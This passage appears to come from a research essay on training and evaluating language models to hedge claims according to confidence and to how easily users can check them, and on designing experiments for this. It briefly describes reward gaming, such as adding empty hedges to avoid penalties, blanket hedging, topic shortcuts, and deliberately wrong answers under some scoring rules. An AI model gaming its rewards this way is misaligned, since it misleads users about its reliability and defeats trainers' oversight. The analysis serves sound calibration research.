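A rising confidence threshold is useful only if the model responds to it. When no threshold is stated, models may answer even when their confidence is very low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma 27B tended to decline only when its confidence fell below about 39%.

Stating a threshold in the prompt may have little effect on how often models decline to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. When Moon added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average share of questions they declined rose from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points. Frontier models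 may do better. Moon cites a later test by Kalai and colleagues in which four of them declined more often as the threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

Training a model to follow the threshold had also failed until recently, and He, He and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the software samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of a group's answers about the court are wrong and unhedged (reward −21.5) and half are hedged (reward 0). The average is −10.75 and the standard deviation is 10.75, so the adjusted rewards are −1 and +1. If answers about the date split the same way, the adjusted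 rewards are again −1 and +1, even though the penalty there is only 1.5. He, He and colleagues found that most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the difference between penalties was lost most of the time.

They first leave out the division. But the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so without the division a few questions with high targets can dominate the training. They therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raise b from 0 to 1. This does not change which choice is best, because every reward for the question is multiplied by the same positive number. By the end of training, an unhedged claim about the court would receive a reward of about 0.04 if right and about −0.96 if wrong.

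With this method, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 made a small Qwen3 model decline more questions, from about 19% to 49%, and raised the accuracy of the answers it did give from about 68% to 81%. That is still well short of the 90% target. The shortfall was much worse on obscure facts. On one set, even a larger model's accuracy was 37 percentage points below the target on average. Training also covered targets only up to 0.90, and the court claim needs a target of about 0.956.

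The alternative is to have the model report its confidence and let ordinary software compare it with the threshold. Moon tried this after using known answers to correct the models' confidence. The threshold did control how often the system answered, from 46% of questions at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon fitted the correction to one set of trivia questions and applied it to a harder set, the system did worse at 0.75 than it would have by declining every question. This approach therefore still depends on a good estimate of confidence.

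### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to report confidence accurately with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, and states its confidence q. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

A wrong answer given with 95% confidence loses about 0.90, while one given with 50% confidence loses 0.25. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and the squared term in this reward is the Brier score. At q = p the expected reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

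Some other proper scoring rules lack that second advantage. If the developer replaced the squared term with a logarithmic one, an answer with an honest stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters and compared it with the same model trained only to be correct. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

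| Questions | Trained only to be correct | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on questions that combine several passages | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Trained and tested on maths | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Trained on the passage questions, tested on six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on the passage questions was nearly the same with RLCR (62.1%) as without it (63.0%). But a gap of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is much too large for a policy that has to distinguish 95% from 96%.

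If RLCR penalised confident errors more when a claim is hard to check, the model would learn to understate its confidence. For example, if the squared penalty for wrong answers about the court counted nine times as much, a model that was 95% sure would score best by reporting 68%. Readers and any software that used the number would then get the mixed signal described earlier.

A safer change follows from *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which derives essentially the same reward by averaging a confidence-target score equally over all thresholds. An unequal average also rewards honest confidence, provided every threshold has some weight, so a developer could give high thresholds more weight for hard-to-check claims. The model would still do best by reporting 95% when it was 95% sure, but training would push it harder to distinguish 90%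 from 99%. A separate rule would then determine whether 95% was enough to state the claim without hedging.

### Training with a simulated reader

RLCR rewards the number a model states, but users mostly read sentences. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, reward a model for what its text leads a reader to believe. Their method has two stages:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on the same topic. A second model summarises them, turning the share of paragraphs that contain a claim into a statement of confidence. The researchers train the first model on these summaries.
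2. The model writes a new paragraph. A simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer.

The reward is −0.05 if the reader assigns the right answer a probability of 95%, −0.69 for 50%, and −3.0 for 5%. The model therefore loses a lot of reward when it states an error without hedging, and a moderate amount every time it writes a vague paragraph.

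The model, Llama 2 7B, was trained on trivia. Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from its paragraphs than from those of a version trained only to be factual, and the accuracy of their forecasts was similar or better. Simulated readers also benefited on science questions, and the model's confidence statements remained fairly well calibrated in biographies, which it had not been trained to write. The style is a drawback, because nearly every sentence in a short biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne had its own confidence statement, from "50% likelihood" to "I am certain".

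The readers had to ignore what they already knew, and the simulated reader used in training cannot look anything up. If it could check claims, and learned the truth with a probability equal to the catch rate, the wording would matter in only 10% of cases for the date and 90% for the court. Training would then put nine times as much weight on getting the court claim's wording right. But the best wording would still be the one that led the reader to the correct probability. To make the model more cautious than that, the developer would have to base the reward on the reader's decision, counting both the harm from a mistake and the value lost by hedging.

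A simulated reader that can check claims would also train the model to make them easier to check, as in the prover-verifier games described earlier. If quoting the statute made the reader more likely to discover the truth, the model would earn more reward by quoting it.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, already train on the reader's decision. A speaker model gives ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A listener model sees each answer with the key words removed, so that it has to judge by the tone and detail, and accepts or rejects it. The researchers then rank the outcomes:

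- best: the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one
- worse: the listener rejects a right answer
- worst: the listener accepts a wrong answer

A model can be trained on pairs of better and worse answers to the same question, so that it becomes more likely to give the better one. In a small test of this method, five people judged answers to questions they could not answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, but almost the same number of right answers (31 and 30). On a larger test set, the trained model also declined to answer about 25% of questions, up from less than 1%, although its training data contained no examples of declining.

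Making the listener stricter about hard-to-check claims, to account for the effort of checking them, could backfire. A stricter listener accepts only answers that sound very confident, so the speaker would learn to sound *more* confident when it was right about the court. The ranking itself doesn't help either, because it is the same for both claims and doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another.

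Letting the listener check claims would work better. The listener would reject 90% of wrong dates however confident they sounded, but only 10% of wrong claims about the court. Training would then penalise the speaker much more for overconfidence on the court claim. The developer could also give more weight to pairs in which the listener accepts a serious error.

### Making the claim less specific

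*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a system that makes a claim less specific instead of adding words like "probably". The system samples 100 answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and starts with the most common group. It then adds the other groups one or a few at a time, closest in meaning first. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the system adds 2019 before 2016. At each step, a language model writes a claim that covers all the answers included so far, such as "around 2020".

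The system then uses questions with known answers and a statistical test called Learn-Then-Test to find how many of the sampled answers a claim must cover to reach a chosen accuracy. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range. The researchers also trained a model to rewrite claims at four levels of confidence, from "guess" to "certain".

This method would need the least change of the four to account for how hard a claim is to check. Without retraining the rewriter, a developer could ask it for a higher confidence level when a claim is harder to check. The wording would still match the model's confidence, because the model is more confident in the weaker claim. The tenant might read that "courts have sometimes refused to enforce bans like this one".

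But weaker claims can be useless. As the required confidence rose, Jiang and colleagues' rewriter changed a man's date of birth from 8 May 1994 to the year 1994, and then to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". Vagueness can also make a claim harder to check. The tenant could ask a lawyer whether a court would enforce clause 14, but would struggle to show that "courts have sometimes refused" is wrong. A policy of being vaguer when the catch rate is low could therefore lower it further. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy on questions like those used to set the level. For the court claim, the developer would need similar disputes with known outcomes.

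### How the training could go wrong

With a penalty of 21.5, a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by hedging every claim. If it is right 80% of the time, stating every claim flatly earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 21.5 = −3.5 per claim, and hedging every claim earns 0. Raising the penalty before the model has a useful confidence signal would therefore probably teach it to hedge constantly. Training by He and colleagues included some questions with a target of 0, for which answering is always at least as good as declining. A developer could similarly include many claims where a hedge loses points.

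Training could also teach the model to judge how hard a claim is to check by its topic. It might hedge about law and medicine but state claims about geography without hedging. The tenant would then get a hedge on "Clause 14 bans subletting", which they can confirm by reading the clause. Moon found a similar shortcut after training a model to answer only when its estimated chance of being right was above a stated threshold. The model had mostly learned which questions tend to be hard, rather than which ones it could answer. It also became much less cautious when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the share of questions it answered jumped from 1% to more than 90%. Training went better with a second model, so this outcome is not inevitable. A developer could make the shortcut less useful by including claims on the same topic that are easy and hard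 to check, and the same claim addressed to users with different access and skills.

A subtler problem is that the model may learn to hedge just to escape blame. If any hedge avoids the penalty, the model can add "generally" or "you may wish to consult a lawyer" to every sentence and never lose points. Graders may count such phrases as hedges even if readers barely notice them. In three of the four model families in Moon's main tests, nearly all the replies that the grader classed as declining to answer did not say so in their first sentence. Scoring the effect on a reader, as Band and colleagues do, would make empty hedges less rewarding. So would penalising hedged errors, as the version of the score based on the tenant's losses does.

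### Claims that trainers cannot mark

All of these rewards depend on someone knowing whether the claim was right. This makes the training partly circular, because the claims that most need caution are often the hardest for trainers to grade.

Bad marking could even reverse the policy. Suppose a grader recognises only 10% of wrong claims about courts and marks the rest as right. Nine out of ten errors then earn a point, and only one in ten loses 21.5 points. The model now scores better on average by stating a court claim flatly whenever its confidence is above about 56%, instead of 95.6%. If the grader marks dates perfectly, the threshold for the date is still 60%. Despite setting a much larger penalty for the court claim, the developer would have trained the model to be less careful about it than about the date.

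Trainers can avoid part of this problem because how hard a claim is to check depends on the user. They can take a claim they are able to mark, such as a figure from an expensive company database, and vary whether the prompt says the user has a subscription. The answer key stays the same, so the model can learn how its wording should change with the difficulty of checking. It can't learn this way how often it is right about unusual clauses in leases. For that, the developer would have to pay experts, wait for court rulings, or hope that calibration carries over from other subjects.

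Training could also use the model's own confidence, so that nobody has to mark the answers. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trains models to say "I'm not sure" on questions where their original confidence was low, and to keep their own answers elsewhere. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as in the research that Yona and colleagues reviewed, which makes it useful but far from perfect. The method could teach a model to express uncertainty about the court claim if its confidence in the claim is already low. But if the model is confident in a wrong answer about the law, the training will teach it to keep that answer.

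## How the behaviour could be tested

If a chatbot hedged more on 100 questions about court rulings than on 100 about leases, that would be weak evidence that it hedges more because users can't easily check the rulings. The chatbot is probably also less sure about the rulings, and a mistake about them may do more harm.

The difference in confidence could be large. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models' answers were wrong 57.4% of the time on specialist questions and 34.0% on general ones. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of specialism, because about half of the specialist questions came from a set written to make models answer wrongly.

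### How context already changes hedging

A model may also learn to hedge differently on different subjects. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in news articles, books, scientific papers and other texts, and found that the mix varied with the kind of text. Expressions common in these texts also tended to be common in models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. If a model learned about law from heavily hedged documents, it might hedge about law even when it was confident.

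They then asked six commercial models 100 questions from each of several subjects. The models varied greatly between subjects in whether they expressed confidence in words, numbers, both or neither. The questions differed too, so their difficulty could explain part of this variation.

In another of their tests, the models answered the same 250 trivia questions while playing different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation or a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence in words or numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. How well their wording matched their accuracy also changed drastically.

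These models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old. The roles also changed the relationship between speaker and listener, not what the listener could check. But if hedging shifts this easily, differences a tester didn't intend could also affect it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. A user who "can't get hold of" a document might sound more anxious than one who has it, so a fair test has to keep the tone the same for both.

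### What existing evaluations measure

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's public test of whether its models follow the Model Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer from 1 to 7 five times, using the Spec and a short marking guide, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

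The suite has fewer than three conversations per clause, which Guo and Wolfe call a "low-resolution view". They don't mention any pairs of conversations that differ only in what the user can check, and the 2025 rules on uncertainty gave them no particular reason to write any. The pass mark would also hide small differences. If "The fee is unlawful" and "The fee is probably unlawful" both scored 6, they would both count as compliant.

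*SpecEval* (2025) is broader, with 2,360 prompts based on the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It found consistent gaps between those rules and the behaviour of 16 models. Like OpenAI's suite, it tests whether models follow their developers' rules, so it is poorly suited to testing a policy that those rules leave out.

The faithfulness score described earlier has a different limitation, because it counts any mismatch between a hedge and the chatbot's confidence as an error. If a chatbot is 95% confident and states a claim flatly, it scores 0.95. If it hedges because the user can't check the claim, and readers take the hedge to mean 70% confidence, it scores 0.75. A developer who trained a chatbot to hedge more on hard-to-check claims would therefore see its score fall even if the policy worked as intended.

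Tests of whether models decline to answer (abstention) usually vary the question or the stated confidence threshold. Sadi and colleagues removed details from questions, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models declined or asked for the missing detail 33.7% of the time and otherwise guessed. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong guesses and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the full questions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

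The same study comes closest to testing the effect of a user's ability to check claims. The models answered 50 harmless medical questions from an anonymous user, a patient, a physician and a researcher, but Sadi and colleagues measured the length of these answers, not their hedging. On a separate set of safety questions, they recorded whether the models added a safety warning. A model can give such a warning without doubting the claim, as in "Never mix bleach and ammonia."

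*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) uses a more tightly controlled method. It keeps the question and the suggested wrong answer the same, varies whether the user suggests that answer neutrally, assertively or on the authority of an expert such as a senior economist, and measures how often the model switches its answer. A test of hedging could use the same method and vary only what the user is able to check.

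### Changing the user instead of the claim

In the proposed test, every version of an item would give the chatbot the same news report about the landlord's company and the same question, "Did the company make a profit in 2019?" Only the user's introduction would change.

| | £20 at stake | £300 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| User can check | "I have its 2019 accounts here but haven't opened them. If it made a profit, I'll pay it £20 in advance." | "I have its 2019 accounts here but haven't opened them. If it made a profit, I'll pay it £300 in advance." |
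| User cannot check | "I don't have its 2019 accounts and can't get them. If it made a profit, I'll pay it £20 in advance." | "I don't have its 2019 accounts and can't get them. If it made a profit, I'll pay it £300 in advance." |

The user must not paste the accounts into the chat, because the chatbot would then have better evidence and more reason to be confident.

A test that used only very high stakes could find no effect of how easily users can check a claim, even in a model that followed the threshold formula perfectly. Suppose a chatbot is 95% confident, the two users would catch 90% and 10% of errors, and the other numbers in the formula stay as they were for the tenant's lease. With £20 at stake, the chatbot should state the claim flatly to both users. With £300 at stake, the thresholds are about 0.87 and 0.985, so it should hedge only to the user who would catch only 10% of errors.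 With £5,000 at stake, both thresholds are above 0.99, so it should hedge to both.

A second set of items could vary the users' skill. Both users would have the accounts, but one would be an accountant and the other an architect. Both would need to state an occupation, because Sadi and colleagues found that stating any identity made answers about 45% longer than those given to anonymous users, and longer answers have room for more hedges.

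Researchers would measure the model's confidence separately in each version by repeated sampling, to see whether the introduction had changed its confidence as well as its wording. Twenty repeats are too few to identify claims near the threshold, because if the model gives the same answer 95% of the time, the estimate has a standard error of about five percentage points. With 500 repeats, the standard error falls to about one percentage point.

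A model can also hedge consistently but inaccurately. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that any method of estimating calibration without known answers can be badly wrong in the worst case. Known answers help, but calibration is still hard to measure precisely when errors are rare. On a benchmark of 14,042 questions, the smallest calibration error that testers could reliably detect is about 0.028, according to the paper, compared with 0.006 for accuracy. This problem affects the matched design less than a comparison of topics, because a model that is overconfident about the company's profit is probably equally overconfident in all four versions.

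Invented users are a weakness of the design. Real users seldom say what they can check, so a model might respond to an explicit statement that the user can't check something in a test but miss subtler signs in an ordinary conversation. A short profile also makes expertise look more fixed than it is. In *ExPerT* (2026), people's ratings of their own expertise varied between subtopics and changed during a session as they became more familiar with a subject or met something unexpected.

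A profile can also add something the researchers didn't mean to test. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the patient said, "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", even when the question was about ladders or grease fires. The patient received safety warnings in 99.2% of answers, against 90.8% for the anonymous user, but the mention of a prescription may have prompted the extra caution. Trying several wordings of each introduction would make such effects easier to spot. Researchers could then repeat the test with real conversations in which users later reported what they could check.

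### Scoring the wording

Counting hedging words is easy but crude. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes an automated audit that labels an answer unhedged if it contains no hedging markers. A count like this could treat "the tenant may sublet" as a hedge, even though "may" gives permission here. It also gives "almost certainly" and "possibly" the same weight.

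Decisiveness, the part of the faithfulness score that depends on wording, is a better measure. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes how to score it. A language model, prompted with a few examples, extracts each claim from an answer and rates how certain the claim sounds. "The company made a profit" might score 1, and "The company probably made a profit" 0.7. Hedging is then 1 minus decisiveness, which gives 0 for the first claim and 0.3 for the second.

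The judge should see the answer without the user's introduction, or it might score the same sentence differently for different users. Software should remove the hedges before another model grades whether the claim is right. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that expressions of certainty and doubt swayed all the model judges when they had to pick the better of two answers. More capable judges were generally swayed less, so current ones may do better.

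People should score a sample too. Tao and colleagues have released a set of hedging expressions with confidence ratings from people, which researchers could use to check the judge. Human scoring also has problems. Sadi and colleagues' middle category covered both "likely" and plain statements, so it would give "The company made a profit" and "The company likely made a profit" the same code. Their two raters agreed only moderately on hedging at first (kappa = 0.50), then perfectly after rereading the definitions. Agreement did not guarantee accuracy, since both raters had marked many requests for missing details as wrong answers, and the researchers eventually corrected 247 labels.

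### What each view predicts

With the scores in hand, researchers could fit this regression:

hedging = a + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × checking cost + b₃ × stakes.

Checking difficulty is coded as 0 for the user with the accounts and 1 for the user without them. Stakes are coded as 0 for £20 and 1 for £300. The coefficient b₂ is the average extra hedging when the user can't check, with confidence and stakes held fixed. The analysis should also account for the four versions of each item sharing a claim.

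| View | Predicted b₂ | What else should change when the user can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges report confidence alone | 0 | Nothing |
| Hedge more on hard-to-check claims | Above 0 | Nothing |
| Make claims easier to check | 0 | More quotations, accessible sources or worked steps |

The coefficient b₂ doesn't show whether a model only reports its confidence or also helps users check its claims, so researchers would need a second regression with that help as the outcome.

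Suppose the chatbot is 95% confident and writes "probably" only to the user who can't check and has £300 at stake. Its hedging score is 0.3 in that version and 0 in the other three. Being unable to check makes no difference at £20 and raises the score by 0.3 at £300, so b₂ is the average of the two effects, 0.15. Adding a term for difficulty of checking multiplied by stakes would show that the whole effect came from the £300 versions.

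An estimate near zero is informative only if it is precise. If the difference in hedging between paired answers has a standard deviation of 0.25, researchers need about 600 independent pairs to estimate the average difference to within 0.02. The test also needs claims on which the views disagree. A model that is 50% confident in a claim would probably hedge to everyone, so even thousands of such claims would not show whether it hedges more to users who cannot easily check.

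### Testing the effect on people

A model could hedge exactly as its developer intended and still leave users worse off, so the more important test is an experiment with people. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of three versions of the same chatbot:

- hedges that depend only on confidence
- the same hedges, plus extra caution when the participant can't easily check a claim
- hedges that depend only on confidence, plus quotations and links

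Every group would see the same claims, and for each claim, half of the participants would have the document needed to check it. Everyone could look things up before choosing whether to act on the claim or take a safe option, with real money at stake. To produce differently hedged wordings of the claims, researchers could adapt the prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, which tells a model to match a set of target hedges while preserving the answer's meaning.

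The hedges should reflect the model's actual confidence rather than the researchers' knowledge of which claims are false. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports results for both kinds of hedge. When the researchers hedged every wrong statement and no right ones, people's acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for the right ones. When the model's own uncertainty determined the hedges, only 69% of the hedged statements were wrong. Acceptance of the errors it flagged fell from 57% to 41%, while acceptance of the right statements it flagged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. Neither change was statistically significant, but an experiment with perfectly placed hedges would clearly risk overstating the benefits of hedging.

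Researchers should record what people do as well as how much they trust the answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared four ways of presenting an AI's answers. People's confidence in those answers did not differ significantly between the four, but their confidence in their own final answers did. The main outcomes would be how often people act on false claims, how often they reject correct ones, how long they take, and how good their decisions are.

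In this invented result, each group has 1,000 claims, of which 900 are right. Acting on a right claim earns £10, acting on a wrong one loses £50, and the safe option earns nothing. Time costs 25p a minute.

| Group | Uncaught errors | Right claims rejected | Minutes spent | Good decisions | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 60 | 90 | 500 | 85.0% | £4,975 |
| Extra caution when checking is hard | 45 | 200 | 600 | 75.5% | £4,600 |
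| Confidence only, with sources | 50 | 80 | 800 | 87.0% | £5,500 |

Extra caution prevents 15 errors, which saves £750. But participants also reject 110 more correct claims, which costs £1,100, and spend extra time worth £25, so they end up £375 worse off. A developer who counted only uncaught errors would still call the policy a success and prefer it to providing sources.

The ranking depends on the cost of an error. If an error cost more than £75, extra caution would beat hedges based only on confidence, and above £230 it would also beat sources. Researchers should therefore publish the counts as well as the total, so that a hospital and a quiz website can each apply their own costs. They should also report results separately for participants with and without the document, since a policy could help people who can't check while annoying everyone else.

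The experiment would have to be large because the chatbot is usually right. Each group would need to judge about 173 false claims to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45% in the share of false claims that participants miss. If one claim in ten is false, that means about 1,730 claims per group, and more if some participants are much more careful than others. Making half the claims false would reduce the total to about 350 per group, but participants might learn to distrust everything.

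Researchers could first try the experiment on simulated users such as those in *PA-User*, which estimate each source's reliability separately and recover some of their effort budget after each session. This might help the researchers choose how many claims to show per session, but it could not replace the human experiment.
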